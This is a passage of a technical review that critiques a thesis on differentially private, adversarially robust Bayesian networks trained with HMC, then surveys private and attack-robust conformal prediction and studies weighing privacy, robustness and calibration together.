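The robust part of the loss has a very small weight. On MNIST α is 0.993, which leaves 0.7% for the worst case, while Wicker and colleagues gave it 75%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they mixed probabilities and Ghitu mixes losses. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, but the IBP bound is so loose that the worst-case loss is 50. Mixing probabilities gives a loss of about 1.5, which stays there even if the bound gets looser. Mixing losses gives 0.993 × 0.105 + 0.007 × 50, or about 0.45, and this keeps rising with the worst-case loss. So a weight of 0.7% can still push a network away from very loose bounds. But once the worst-case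 probability of the correct label reaches 0.2, the robust term adds only 0.01 to the loss and has little influence.

Step 3 also differs from DP-SGD because it clips the average gradient of the batch, while DP-SGD clips each image's gradient before adding them up. (DP-CERT averages before clipping too, but only over copies of the same image.) Clipping the average to a length of at most C still limits what one image can do, because replacing an image can change the result by at most 2C. But the noise has to hide a change of up to 2C however large the batch is. If the algorithm clipped each image's gradient first, replacing one image could change the average by at most 2C divided by the batch size, and the same noise would hide that change much better.

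A more serious problem is that the pseudocode saves the weights only when the test accepts a proposal, whereas a correct sampler counts the old weights again after every rejection. Suppose only two settings of the weights are possible, A with a probability of 90% and B with 10%, and the sampler always proposes switching. It should spend, on average, nine rounds at A for every round at B. If it records only the accepted switches, A and B appear equally often. Unless the code differs from the pseudocode, the collected networks don't follow the posterior, contrary to the thesis's claim that the algorithm preserves HMC's convergence.

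### Results on MNIST

The MNIST network has one hidden layer of 512 neurons and about 407,000 weights. Ghitu tested it at r = 0.075 in the L∞ norm. The last column shows how well the network's confidence distinguishes digits from Fashion-MNIST clothing, on a scale where guessing would score 50%.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | ECE | Detecting clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
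| Ordinary, not Bayesian | 98.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0.003 | 54.9% |
| Plain HMC | 87.9% | 51.9% | 0% | 0.178 | 80.4% |
| Private HMC | 77.4% | 42.1% | 0% | 0.126 | 76.4% |
| Robust HMC | 89.5% | 83.4% | 68.7% | 0.244 | 73.7% |
| Private and robust HMC | 87.1% | 82.2% | 57.5% | 0.067 | 72.1% |

Adding the privacy noise to robust HMC lowered clean accuracy by only 2.4 points and certified accuracy by 11.2, but the two networks also differed in training radius. The robust network trained at r = 0.1 and the combined one at r = 0.075, because the noise made training at the larger radius too difficult. A smaller training radius usually helps clean accuracy and can reduce certified accuracy, so it may have offset some of the loss in clean accuracy and caused some of the loss in certified accuracy. In a later test, accuracy and certified accuracy both fell sharply as the combined network's training radius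 increased.

The baseline is also weak. Plain HMC was 10 points less accurate than ordinary training, although Feng and colleagues got 99.3% on MNIST using HMC with a different network. Each of Ghitu's chains ran for only 60 rounds, which may have been too few to explore the posterior of a network with 407,000 weights. A small loss of accuracy compared with plain HMC therefore doesn't mean that combining privacy and robustness has little effect on accuracy. The combined network was 11 points less accurate than ordinary training.

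The private network without robust training did worst, almost 10 points below the combined one. There is no obvious reason why a harder training task should raise accuracy so much, but the networks' starting points may explain the gap. Wicker and colleagues started ordinary HMC from random weights but robust HMC from a network they had already trained. If Ghitu did the same, the combined network had a large head start.

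The combined network had the lowest ECE of the four HMC networks, though ordinary training gave an ECE about 20 times lower. Ghitu attributes the combined network's lead over the other three to the noise acting as regularisation, a restraint on fitting the training data too closely. The smaller training radius is another possible cause, since robust training tends to make networks underconfident. The robust network was certainly underconfident, because overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. Its error rate was 0.105 and its ECE was 0.244, so at least 0.139 of the ECE must come from underconfidence. Temperature scaling could probably remove much of that without any Bayesian method.

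DP-SGD also achieved better accuracy and calibration, with a real privacy guarantee. In *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, it reached 94.0% accuracy on MNIST with an ECE of 0.034 at ε = 0.5, and 97.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.023 at ε = 8. Those results came from a different network without robust training, but they show that 87.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.067 are poor for a private MNIST model.

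The scores for detecting clothing favour the HMC networks because of how Ghitu computed them. The score, called AUROC, normally measures how often a randomly chosen digit gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen piece of clothing. Ghitu first replaced each confidence with a yes or no, depending on whether it was above 0.5, which discards the ranking. A network that gives every digit a confidence of 0.99 and every piece of clothing 0.8 ranks them perfectly, but it scores only 50% because all of them pass the threshold. Ordinary networks are often this confident, so the 54.9% may reflect the threshold more than the network. The thesis also reports an ECE for this task, but it is exactly 50.0% for five of the seven MNIST models, so it is unlikely to measure anything useful.

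### Results on chest X-rays

PneumoniaMNIST is a public set of 5,856 children's chest X-rays, shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels, which a model must label as normal or pneumonia. For this dataset, Ghitu used a small convolutional network and a much smaller radius, r = 0.01, because larger radii were too hard to certify. Ghitu trained and attacked all the networks at this radius.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | ECE | Detecting clothing |
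|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, not Bayesian | 87.0% | 74.5% | 80.1% | 0.110 | 35.7% |
| Plain HMC | 89.3% | 80.8% | 0% | 0.049 | 52.3% |
| Private HMC | 86.9% | 80.3% | 0% | 0.075 | 49.5% |
| Robust HMC | 85.7% | 76.3% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 46.3% |
| Private and robust HMC | 83.8% | 77.9% | 73.9% | 0.121 | 53.8% |

Two of the networks have a higher certified accuracy than accuracy under PGD, which should be impossible because a sound certificate rules out every attack within its radius. The robust HMC network has a certified accuracy of 78.04% and an accuracy under PGD of 76.28%. These are 487 and 476 of the 624 test images, so the network must have misclassified at least 11 certified images under PGD. For the ordinary network, the difference is 35 images. There must be an error in the certification, the attack or the table. The combined network's certified accuracy of 73.9% is possible,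 since its accuracy under PGD is 77.9%, but if these figures come from the same code, they aren't reliable either. The MNIST table has no such contradiction.

Even if the 73.9% is correct, it is only about 11 points higher than the combined network would have scored by labeling every test image as pneumonia. Pneumonia is the more common label, so doing that would give a certified accuracy of 62.5%. On MNIST, where the digits are about equally common, giving every image the same label would give a certified accuracy of only about 10%.

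Robust training also didn't help against the actual attack. The plain and private HMC networks, trained without it, were more accurate under PGD than the two trained with it. The combined network had the worst calibration of the five, and its score for detecting clothing was barely above chance, so a doctor couldn't rely on it to flag an image that isn't an X-ray. Ghitu suggests that the low detection scores are due to the harder task and the greater difference between X-rays and clothing, but a greater difference should make clothing easier to recognise.

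### Recomputing the privacy loss

For k rounds of L moves each, Ghitu calculates the accumulated privacy loss as

μ = chains × [k / (2a²) + 2k(L + 1) / (2b²)],

where a and b again set the noise in the acceptance test and in the gradients. (The thesis calls the rounds "epochs".) This is the DP-HMC formula multiplied by the number of chains, with the gradient term doubled. On MNIST there were three chains, k was 60, L was 120, and a and b were both 0.05, so

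μ = 3 × [60/0.005 + 2 × 60 × 121/0.005] = 8,748,000.

On PneumoniaMNIST, with k = 80, L = 24 and a = b = 0.1, μ is 612,000.

A formula that Räisä and colleagues use turns μ into a privacy budget. If Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from the middle, then for any ε,

δ = Φ((μ − ε)/√(2μ)) − e^ε · Φ(−(μ + ε)/√(2μ)).

When μ is large, δ stays close to 1 until ε is nearly as large as μ. At δ = 0.00001, the MNIST model has an ε of about 8.8 million and the PneumoniaMNIST model about 617,000. On MNIST, e^ε is a number with about 3.8 million digits, so the guarantee offers no meaningful privacy protection.

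The reason is that the sampler adds very little noise and uses the data very often. With b = 0.05, the noise is a twentieth of the largest change that one image can make to a gradient. In the worst case, an attacker who saw a single noisy gradient could tell with near certainty whether that image was in the data, and the three MNIST chains compute 21,780 such gradients.

Ghitu calls both bounds vacuous, which contradicts the abstract's claim to have achieved differential privacy. The thesis adds that the true privacy loss is lower, because each gradient uses only a batch of images and is averaged over it. This doesn't make the guarantee meaningful, because averaging doesn't help when the clipping comes afterwards, and the acceptance test in the pseudocode uses the whole dataset. The acceptance tests alone would make μ 36,000 on MNIST and 12,000 on PneumoniaMNIST, even if the gradients added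 nothing to it.

Other parts of the accounting are also questionable, though they don't change this conclusion. Ghitu doubles the gradient term because the algorithm supposedly clips two gradients at every step, one for the original images and one for the worst case. But the pseudocode mixes the two gradients first and clips once, so the doubling seems unnecessary. Without the doubling, μ on MNIST would be 4,392,000.

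Ghitu also lowers the clipping limit C to test how stronger privacy affects accuracy, but this doesn't strengthen privacy, because the noise is proportional to C and so μ doesn't depend on it. On MNIST, the tighter clipping reduced accuracy from 87.1% to 79.1% and certified accuracy from about 58% to 40%.

A vacuous guarantee doesn't prove that the networks leak. A membership inference attack could have measured how much they reveal in practice, but Ghitu left that for future work. The result might not be good, since robust training made Song and colleagues' networks leak more.

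### Why the tighter setting learns almost nothing

Ghitu then tried settings with much more noise and fewer uses of the data. The table compares them with the main MNIST runs. The last row gives the distance in weight space at which the noisy test accepts only 5% of proposals that are exactly as good as the current weights.

| | Main runs | Tighter runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chains | 3 | 1 |
| Rounds per chain | 60 | 1 to 21 |
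| Moves per round | 120 | 10 |
| a and b | 0.05 | 2 |
| Greatest length of the clipped gradient | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Noise added to each weight's gradient | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Distance at which the test accepts 5% | 80 | 10 |

In the tighter runs, μ grows by 1/8 + 22/8 = 2.875 per round. At δ = 0.00001, ε is already about 12.5 after one round and about 106 after 21. Even these runs offer weak protection, because an ε of 12.5 allows a factor of about 270,000.

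Accuracy, robustness and uncertainty hardly changed over the 21 rounds. The gradients contain almost no usable information. Noise of 0.4 in each of 407,000 coordinates has a total length of about 255, while the clipped gradient has a length of at most 0.1. Some of the noise cancels over the 11 gradients in a round, but the rest is about 770 times as long as the combined signal, even if all the gradients point the same way. In the main runs, the same calculation gives a factor of about 6. The sampler therefore proposes moves in nearly random directions, and a random change to the weights rarely improves a network that already works.

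The acceptance test then rejects most proposals that are far from the current weights. Räisä and colleagues add noise to the test in proportion to the distance between the old and new weights, because a single record can affect the comparison more when that distance is larger. The correction for this noise grows with the square of the distance. At a distance of 10, each weight has changed by only about 0.016 on average, yet the test accepts just 5% of proposals that are as good as the current weights. At a distance of 20, it accepts fewer than one in 10,000. So the chain mostly stays where it is or takes very short steps, and it runs for at most 21 rounds, which is too few for it to move far.

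A useful guarantee would make this much worse. For ε = 3 at δ = 0.00001, μ can be at most about 0.26. To keep the three chains of 60 rounds, the sampler would need about 5,800 times the noise of the main runs. At the original clipping limit of 0.5, the noise in each gradient would have a length of about 185,000. Even if the sampler clipped the gradient of each of the 60,000 training images separately and added them up, as DP-HMC does, the sum would have a length of at most 30,000. The test would accept only 5% of proposals that were as good as the current weights and 0.014 away from them, or about 0.00002 per weight. The prior gives each weight a standard deviation of almost 4, so the sampler could explore almost none of the range that is plausible under the prior.

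More patients would help, because their gradients add up while the noise needed to hide one patient stays the same. But MNIST has only 60,000 training images, and the X-ray set has 4,708. Räisä and colleagues found that even 100,000 records were too few for models with at most 10 parameters.

### The pre-trained starting point

Ghitu mentions that the first chain started from a pre-trained network and stayed near it. The privacy formula covers only what happens after the start, so it assumes that the starting weights reveal nothing about the private data. If the pre-training used the same X-rays without differential privacy, those weights could expose a patient before sampling began. Ghitu doesn't say which data the pre-training used or whether the pre-training was private.

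This matters most in the tighter setting, where the model hardly moves. Suppose a hospital trains an ordinary network to 87% accuracy on its patients' X-rays, then runs a private sampler that rejects every proposal. The final model still has 87% accuracy and a small calculated μ, but it is the same non-private network. The hospital could avoid the problem by starting from random weights or by pre-training on public images. It could also pre-train on the patients' X-rays with DP-SGD, as long as it added that privacy loss to the total.

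Wicker and colleagues had good reason to start robust HMC from a trained network. It put the chain closer to weights that fit the data, and they made no claim about privacy. Räisä and colleagues also started their private chains close to the true parameters, which they described as imitating a rough first search that used a very small privacy budget. A real application would have to run that search and count the privacy budget it used.

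### Other attempts

No later study seems to have trained one model for all three properties with a meaningful ε. An earlier paper, *Spatial-Temporal-Fusion BNN* (Lei, Tu and colleagues, 2021), came close to testing all three, though it measured privacy only by attacking the models. The researchers trained networks normally for 200 epochs and then replaced only the first layer with a Bayesian one. They trained that layer for another 30 epochs with Bayes by Backprop and left the other layers unchanged.

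They chose the first layer because of an experiment on small networks. When they reset and retrained one layer at a time, the last layer returned to nearly the same weights, while the first ended up with very different ones. A distribution over the first layer's weights can therefore represent many different solutions with few extra parameters.

The method improved calibration compared with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 labels. To test robustness and privacy, Lei and colleagues applied it to networks adversarially trained at radii from 0 to 10/255. The partly Bayesian networks were more accurate than the originals under PGD at 10/255. Membership inference attacks were less accurate against them, so the method offset some of the leakage that adversarial training causes.

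The paper reports calibration only for the networks without adversarial training, so it doesn't show a single network with all three properties. The method also doesn't provide differential privacy or a robustness certificate. Every layer after the first keeps its ordinary weights, along with anything those weights have memorised about the training images. The original networks weren't trained for the extra 30 epochs, so some of the improvement may come from retraining the first layer rather than from making it Bayesian.

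The effect on privacy is the opposite of what Galinkin found with dropout. The two studies used different Bayesian methods and different attacks, so they don't necessarily conflict, but together they show that making a network Bayesian doesn't reliably protect its training data.

Other studies combine two of the properties. *Differentially private training of neural networks with Langevin dynamics* (Knolle, Ziller and colleagues, 2021) used a private Bayesian method similar to DP-SGLD. Its ECE was about a fifth of DP-SGD's on MNIST and about half on a set of children's chest X-rays. This suggests that private training can improve calibration on the kind of data that Ghitu used, without HMC's acceptance test.

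*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) trains networks to resist attacks and flag their likely mistakes, but does not include privacy. Its results for standard adversarial training show why uncertainty needs separate attention. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a network trained this way fell from 85.1% on clean images to 54.4% under 100 steps of PGD. Its uncertainty also became less useful for telling correct answers from errors, with AUROC falling from 86.8% to 77.7%.

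## Prediction sets under privacy and under attack

The sampler in Ghitu's experiment used the training data thousands of times to approximate a posterior. Conformal prediction needs no posterior and works with any trained network. It uses some held-out examples once to choose a cut-off, then gives the doctor a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability.

### Choosing the cut-off

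Suppose a hospital's network gives each X-ray a probability of "normal", "viral pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia", and the hospital has kept 1,000 labelled X-rays out of training. To get sets that contain the true label 90% of the time, split conformal prediction goes like this:

1. Give each of the 1,000 X-rays a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to its true label.
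2. Sort the scores and take the 901st smallest as the cut-off. (The rank is 0.9 × 1,001 = 900.9, rounded up.)
3. For a new X-ray, compute the score that each label would have, and include every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. An X-ray with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 gets two labels, and one with 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 gets one.

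The method works because the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions in the sorted list of all the scores, including hers. In 901 of those positions, her score is no higher than the cut-off, so the coverage is 901/1,001, or just over 90%. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 1,001 X-rays is equally probable. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption, but new patients from a different hospital may not. If the network is inaccurate or overconfident, the sets get larger but the coverage still holds.

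The 90% is an average over patients, so it doesn't rule out missing every case of pneumonia, and neither does a low ECE. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. Once the hospital has fixed its 1,000 X-rays, the actual coverage usually lies between 88% and 92%.

### Protecting the calibration data

If the network is differentially private, the guarantee still covers the patients in its training data after conformal prediction, which is post-processing for them. But as Cresswell notes, this doesn't protect the calibration patients. The published cut-off is the 901st smallest score, which is one patient's exact score, so someone who has her X-ray and the network could compute her score and see that it matches.

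In *Private Prediction Sets*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) choose the cut-off with the exponential mechanism. They divide the range of scores into bins, and the mechanism picks a bin edge at random, with edges near a target rank more likely to be picked. The target is higher than the 901st score because the random pick may fall below it. With 1,000 calibration X-rays, 1,000 bins and ε = 1, the target is about the 929th score. At ε = 0.1 it would exceed the 1,000th, and the sets would contain nearly every label.

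The random choice also tends to err upwards. In the ε = 1 example, each extra score above an edge makes that edge about 39% less likely to be chosen, while each extra score below it reduces the likelihood by only about 4%. This protects coverage but makes the sets larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 90% for any distribution of scores, and that under mild conditions the excess over 90% shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(nε), where n is the number of calibration examples.

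The printed pseudocode leaves out a division that limits how much one patient can affect the probabilities. Without it, the true ε in this example could be about seven times the stated one. The omission is probably a misprint, since the coverage proof includes the division.

In their tests, private calibration had little effect on set size, and private training had a larger effect. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the privately trained network was 67% accurate, compared with 73% for the non-private one, and its sets were larger regardless of how the team calibrated them. On chest X-rays with the three labels above, a non-private network with 75% accuracy had a median coverage of 90.4% after private calibration.

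### Binary search

*Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search* (Romanus and Molinari, 2025) finds the cut-off by repeated halving. The algorithm counts how many scores are below 0.5, adds Gaussian noise to the count, and continues in the upper half if the result is less than 901 and in the lower half otherwise. It repeats this about 34 times. If the accumulated privacy loss μ is 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 4, and with 99% probability the final cut-off is within about 17 ranks of the 901st. The algorithm doesn't raise its target rank to compensate for this error, so coverage could fall to about 88%.

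They compared the two methods on simulated data with two labels, 2,400 calibration examples and a private classifier with 75% accuracy. The last column gives ε, calculated from μ with the paper's formula at δ = 0.00001.

| Stated budget | Exponential mechanism: coverage | Set size | Binary search: coverage | Set size | Binary search: ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 2.00 | 90.0% | 1.40 | 2.2 |
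| 0.5 | 94.0% | 1.57 | 90.0% | 1.40 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 92.2% | 1.48 | 90.0% | 1.40 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 90.8% | 1.43 | 90.0% | 1.40 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 90.2% | 1.41 | 90.0% | 1.40 | 31.5 |

The paper treats μ as if it were ε, so the two methods don't have equal privacy within a row. Binary search in the first row has an ε of about 2.2. The exponential mechanism at ε = 3 produced sets only 0.03 labels larger, and it guarantees 90% coverage. Binary search is about 100 times faster, but its coverage can drop below 90% on small samples. With 24 calibration examples, its coverage was 85.3%, compared with 97.9% for the exponential mechanism, whose sets nearly always contained both labels.

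### Calibrating on the training data

Ordinary conformal prediction has to split the data between training and calibration, which leaves fewer examples for each. It can't calibrate on the training examples because a network usually fits them better than new ones, so their scores are too low. Differential privacy limits this gap. If the training is (ε₁, δ)-private, adding a patient to the training data can change the probability that her prediction set misses the true label by at most a factor of e^ε₁, plus δ.

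Jiamei Wu, Ce Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction*, therefore train and calibrate on all the data but lower the target error rate from 0.1 to e^(−ε₁)·(0.1 − δ). At ε₁ = 0.05 the target is about 9.5%, which enlarges the prediction sets only slightly. At ε₁ = 1 it is 3.7%, and at ε₁ = 8 it is 0.003%, so with fewer than about 30,000 records the sets would have to include nearly everything. The method then picks the cut-off with a private quantile at ε₂. Both steps use the same people's data, so the total privacy loss is ε₁ + ε₂.

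The proof of 90% coverage needs two extra assumptions about how the random cut-off relates to the scores of new examples. Jiamei Wu and colleagues leave it to future work to find conditions that an analyst could check. They tested their method on regression datasets, where the output is an interval instead of a set of labels. At a total ε of 0.1, its coverage was closer to 90% than the split method's, and its intervals were shorter. On the smaller datasets, the split method almost always chose the largest score as its cut-off.

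That comparison puts the split method at a disadvantage. It used ε = 0.05 for training and 0.05 for calibration, but those steps use different people's records, so each could have had the full 0.1, as in the private temperature scaling of Zhang and colleagues. The larger budget would have roughly halved the extra margin with 13,000 calibration records, but it wouldn't have helped with 500, because the target would still have exceeded the largest score.

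All three methods require trusting whoever collects the calibration data. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, removes that requirement by having each contributor add noise to their own labels or scores before sharing them.

### Membership inference from prediction sets

*On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies what an attacker can learn about the training data from prediction sets. The attacker trains many imitation networks, half with a particular record and half without it, and learns which outputs are more typical of each group. The attacker then queries the real network once about that record.

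The study compared three kinds of output in simulations with ten labels. The attack worked best with the full list of probabilities, less well with only the true label's probability, and least well with a prediction set. Cresswell cites the study as evidence that prediction sets increase an attacker's success, but the study compares sets only with more detailed outputs. Whether a set reveals more than a single label remains open.

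Overconfidence made all three attacks stronger. The attack on prediction sets was strongest when the probability threshold for including a label was 0.6. A much lower threshold puts every label in the set and a much higher one leaves it empty, so the attacker learns nothing in either case. Making the inclusion of each label partly random weakened the attack, but enough randomness to stop it would also make the sets useless to a doctor.

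### How an attack breaks coverage

The coverage proof assumes that the new X-ray is like the calibration X-rays, and an attacker can break this assumption by altering the image. Suppose the cut-off is 0.8 and the network gives the correct label, viral pneumonia, a probability of 0.7. If a faint change to the image lowers that probability to 0.1, the score rises from 0.3 to 0.9, which is above the cut-off, and the label drops out of the set. According to *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025), such attacks reduce coverage drastically. An attacker can also try to make the sets as large as possible, as *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes, so that coverage holds but the doctor learns little from them.

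One response is to attack the calibration images too. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) shows that this restores exchangeability if both attacks have the same strength. If the real attack is somewhat weaker or stronger, coverage may stay within a tolerance such as 87% to 93%. Calibrating with a stronger attack shifts the range of attack strengths for which this holds but doesn't widen it. The experiments used only FGSM, the one-step attack, and the method gives no guarantee against an attacker who searches harder.

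Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, used stronger attacks, at r = 8/255 in the L∞ norm. On clean images, ordinary networks had average set sizes of 1.03 on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on CIFAR-100. Under attack, coverage held but the sets contained almost all of the 10 or 100 labels. Adversarially trained networks did much better. These are their average set sizes under attack, with coverage between 91% and 96%:

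| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 (objects) | CUB200 (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 2.54 | 14.29 | 23.73 | 17.75 |
| TRADES | 2.49 | 12.22 | 22.82 | 22.29 |
| MART | 3.07 | 15.26 | 28.89 | 25.01 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the newer methods TRADES and MART often enlarge the prediction sets, even though they tend to improve accuracy under attack. The table shows larger sets for MART, but TRADES had smaller sets than standard adversarial training on three of the four datasets. To shrink the sets, the team added a penalty for spreading probability over many labels and gave more weight to promising training examples.

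Cresswell also reports from the same study that adversarial training enlarges prediction sets even on clean images, which fits the evidence that robust networks tend to be underconfident. Qian and Xing find that adversarial training makes the sets smaller, but they compare networks under attack, where ordinary networks do very badly. A hospital that faces few attacks would therefore get less precise answers for most of its patients in exchange for protection.

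### Cut-offs that hold under any attack

A robust prediction set must contain the true label 90% of the time even if an attacker makes the worst possible change within r. Randomized smoothing is one way to achieve this. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains that the method averages each label's score over noisy copies of the image and converts the average into a position on the bell curve. An attack of size r in the L2 norm can move that position by at most r/σ, so raising the cut-off by r/σ keeps every label that belonged in the set before the attack.

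Suppose the calibrated cut-off is an average score of 0.80, which is 0.84 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.125, the cut-off rises by 0.5 to 1.34, or an average score of 0.91. The set then includes labels with an average probability as low as 0.09, instead of 0.20. At r = 0.5, which Liu and colleagues describe as a standard attack size for CIFAR-10, the set would include every label with an average probability above 0.002.

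The method can use only a limited number of noisy copies, so a version with a valid proof must also allow for sampling error. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that this version often produces sets containing every label, though the version's inventors also developed two ways to make the sets smaller. The paper's own approach replaces smoothing with network verification, the family of methods that includes IBP. For example, a verifier can compute a lower bound on each label's score over all images within r of the one received. The original image is one of these, so any label that belonged in its set stays in. This approach works for any norm the verifier supports, but the sets are small only if the bounds are tight.

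*Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) gives a weaker guarantee, which covers most changes drawn at random from a chosen distribution instead of the worst possible change. This guarantee suits accidental damage to an image better than a deliberate attack.

### Combining the three parts

A hospital could combine a private network, a private quantile and a robust cut-off in three steps:

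1. Train a network with DP-SGD on noisy copies of some patients' X-rays, as DP-CERT does.
2. Compute smoothed scores for other patients' X-rays and choose a cut-off between 0 and 1 with the exponential mechanism.
3. Convert the cut-off to the bell-curve scale and add r/σ.

The privacy guarantees carry over without a new proof. If each calibration patient contributes one X-ray, she affects only one score, which is all the private quantile requires. Step 3 is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the guarantees. The two groups of patients don't overlap, so the overall ε is the larger of the two budgets.

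Robust coverage also follows if the smoothed averages are exact. The private quantile ensures that the true label's score on the original image is below the cut-off at least 90% of the time, and no attack within r can raise the score by more than step 3 allows. This holds even if the attacker knows the cut-off. Like ordinary coverage, the guarantee is an average over patients, whereas a DP-CERT certificate applies to a single image.

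The proof needs more work when the number of noisy copies is finite, because the 10% error allowance must cover both errors in the estimated scores and bad draws of the private quantile. Binary search would give only approximate coverage under attack, as it does without an attack. Calibrating on all the training data would require its two extra assumptions to hold for smoothed scores. None of these theorems limits the size of the combined sets.

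The main difficulty is likely to be the size of the prediction sets, because every step makes them larger. Private training does so by lowering accuracy. Suppose the private quantile then raises the cut-off in the earlier example from 0.80 to 0.85. Adding protection at r = 0.125 would raise it to about 0.94, so the set would include any label with an average probability above 0.06. With three possible diagnoses, many sets would contain two or all of them.

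None of the studies of several properties that Cresswell reviews combines privacy, robustness and uncertainty. Qian and Xing cite a related 2025 method by Scholten and Günnemann, which trains several models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions. Its prediction sets are provably robust both to attacks on new images and to tampering with the training data. Robustness to tampering limits how much a few training records can change the sets, but it doesn't guarantee differential privacy.

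## Studies that measure several properties of one model

Cresswell's survey covers fairness and explainability as well as privacy, robustness and uncertainty. For each of the ten pairs of these properties, Cresswell reports that methods for improving either one can harm the other. He concludes that developers can't make a model trustworthy by adding one method per property.

Privacy can also conflict with fairness. DP-SGD can widen the accuracy gap between groups of patients, because images from an underrepresented group tend to have larger gradients, which clipping shrinks the most. Training to close the gap makes the network memorise more about that group, so an attacker can identify its members more easily.

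### What 20 harmful examples prove

Cresswell deliberately looked for harmful interactions and acknowledges that helpful ones exist. He argues that harm must be common because he found it for every pair while considering only one main method per property. But he doesn't count the studies that found no harm. If only a fifth of studies found harm, a reviewer who could choose from 30 independent studies for each of the 20 interactions would still have about a 98% chance of finding at least one harmful example for every interaction.

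Six of the 20 interactions connect privacy, robustness and uncertainty, and the evidence for several is mixed. The effect of private training on robustness depends heavily on the learning rate and clipping limit. Cresswell writes that all six defences in Song and colleagues' experiments increased membership inference, but three reduced it on Fashion-MNIST. A privately fitted temperature can correct much of the overconfidence that clipping causes. Attacks can make prediction sets fail, but adding the sets to a network doesn't make its labels easier to change.

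Even studies of every pair of properties wouldn't establish whether one model can have all three. It might be possible to build a network with any two of them but not with all three. Harmful effects can also cancel out. Private training tends to make networks overconfident, and adversarial training tends to make them underconfident. If one raised a well-calibrated network's average confidence by 8 points and the other lowered it by 8, each alone would harm calibration, but together they might do little damage.

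### Pareto-optimal models

Cresswell proposes a search for Pareto-optimal models. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. The search would adjust the settings of all the methods at once, such as the noise in DP-SGD and the radius in adversarial training. He leaves this search to future work.

*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) applied the idea to existing language models. The table shows five of the eight models it took from DecodingTrust, a 2023 set of tests. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

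| Model | Adversarial robustness | Privacy | Pareto-optimal on these two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.0 | 66.1 | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7 | 70.1 | Yes |
| Vicuna | 52.2 | 73.0 | Yes |
| Llama-2 | 51.0 | 97.4 | Yes |
| MPT | 46.2 | 78.9 | No, Llama-2 is better on both |

The other three models aren't Pareto-optimal on these two properties either. To choose among the remaining four, a hospital could take a weighted average of the two scores. GPT-4 has the highest average if robustness gets more than about 71% of the weight, and Llama-2 has the highest if robustness gets less, so no weighting puts GPT-3.5 or Vicuna first.

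Steinle found the same pattern with more properties. Seven of the eight models were Pareto-optimal across the eight DecodingTrust scores, but only four ever came first in up to 100 million random weightings of those scores. In another collection, 11 of 21 models were Pareto-optimal and only five ever came first. He concludes that the models that never came first would almost never be a user's best choice. But a user may need a minimum score on one property, which a weighted average can't represent. For example, a hospital might require a privacy score of at least 70 and then want the most robust model, which would be GPT-3.5.

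Pareto-optimality also rules out fewer models as the number of properties grows. Four of the eight models are Pareto-optimal on two properties, and seven are on eight. A model with the single highest score on any property is always Pareto-optimal, however low its other scores, so the most accurate network would qualify even if it had no privacy guarantee. None of the eight DecodingTrust scores measures calibration.

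### Conflicting invariances and causal models

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, offer an explanation for the conflicts based on invariance. Each property requires a model's behaviour to stay the same under a certain kind of change. For privacy, the change is adding or removing one person's training record; for fairness, a change in an attribute such as age or sex; and for robustness, a move to a new setting, such as another hospital. Ordinary training uses any pattern that helps prediction, including patterns that these changes would break.

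A method that suppresses every pattern equally, such as adding noise to all the data, also removes useful information. Binkyte and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, to decide which patterns to suppress.

They tested this on 6,000 artificial patients, predicting who would return to hospital within 30 days. In the simulation, age affects a laboratory result and the type of insurance, and all three affect readmission. The team treated the laboratory result as a legitimate reason for a prediction and insurance as an unfair stand-in for age. Each hospital's policies also affect readmission, and its equipment leaves a measurement error that doesn't. The study compared five methods:

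- Use age, insurance, the laboratory result and the measurement error.
- Use the same variables with noise added to each.
- Leave out age and penalise differences between the average predictions for the two age groups.
- Use only the laboratory result and the hospital, as the causal graph recommends.
- Leave out age, but train on data from extra simulated hospitals and on copies of patients with altered insurance types. This requires only part of the graph.

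The model with the full graph scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. The model with partial knowledge did best at a hospital not included in the training data.

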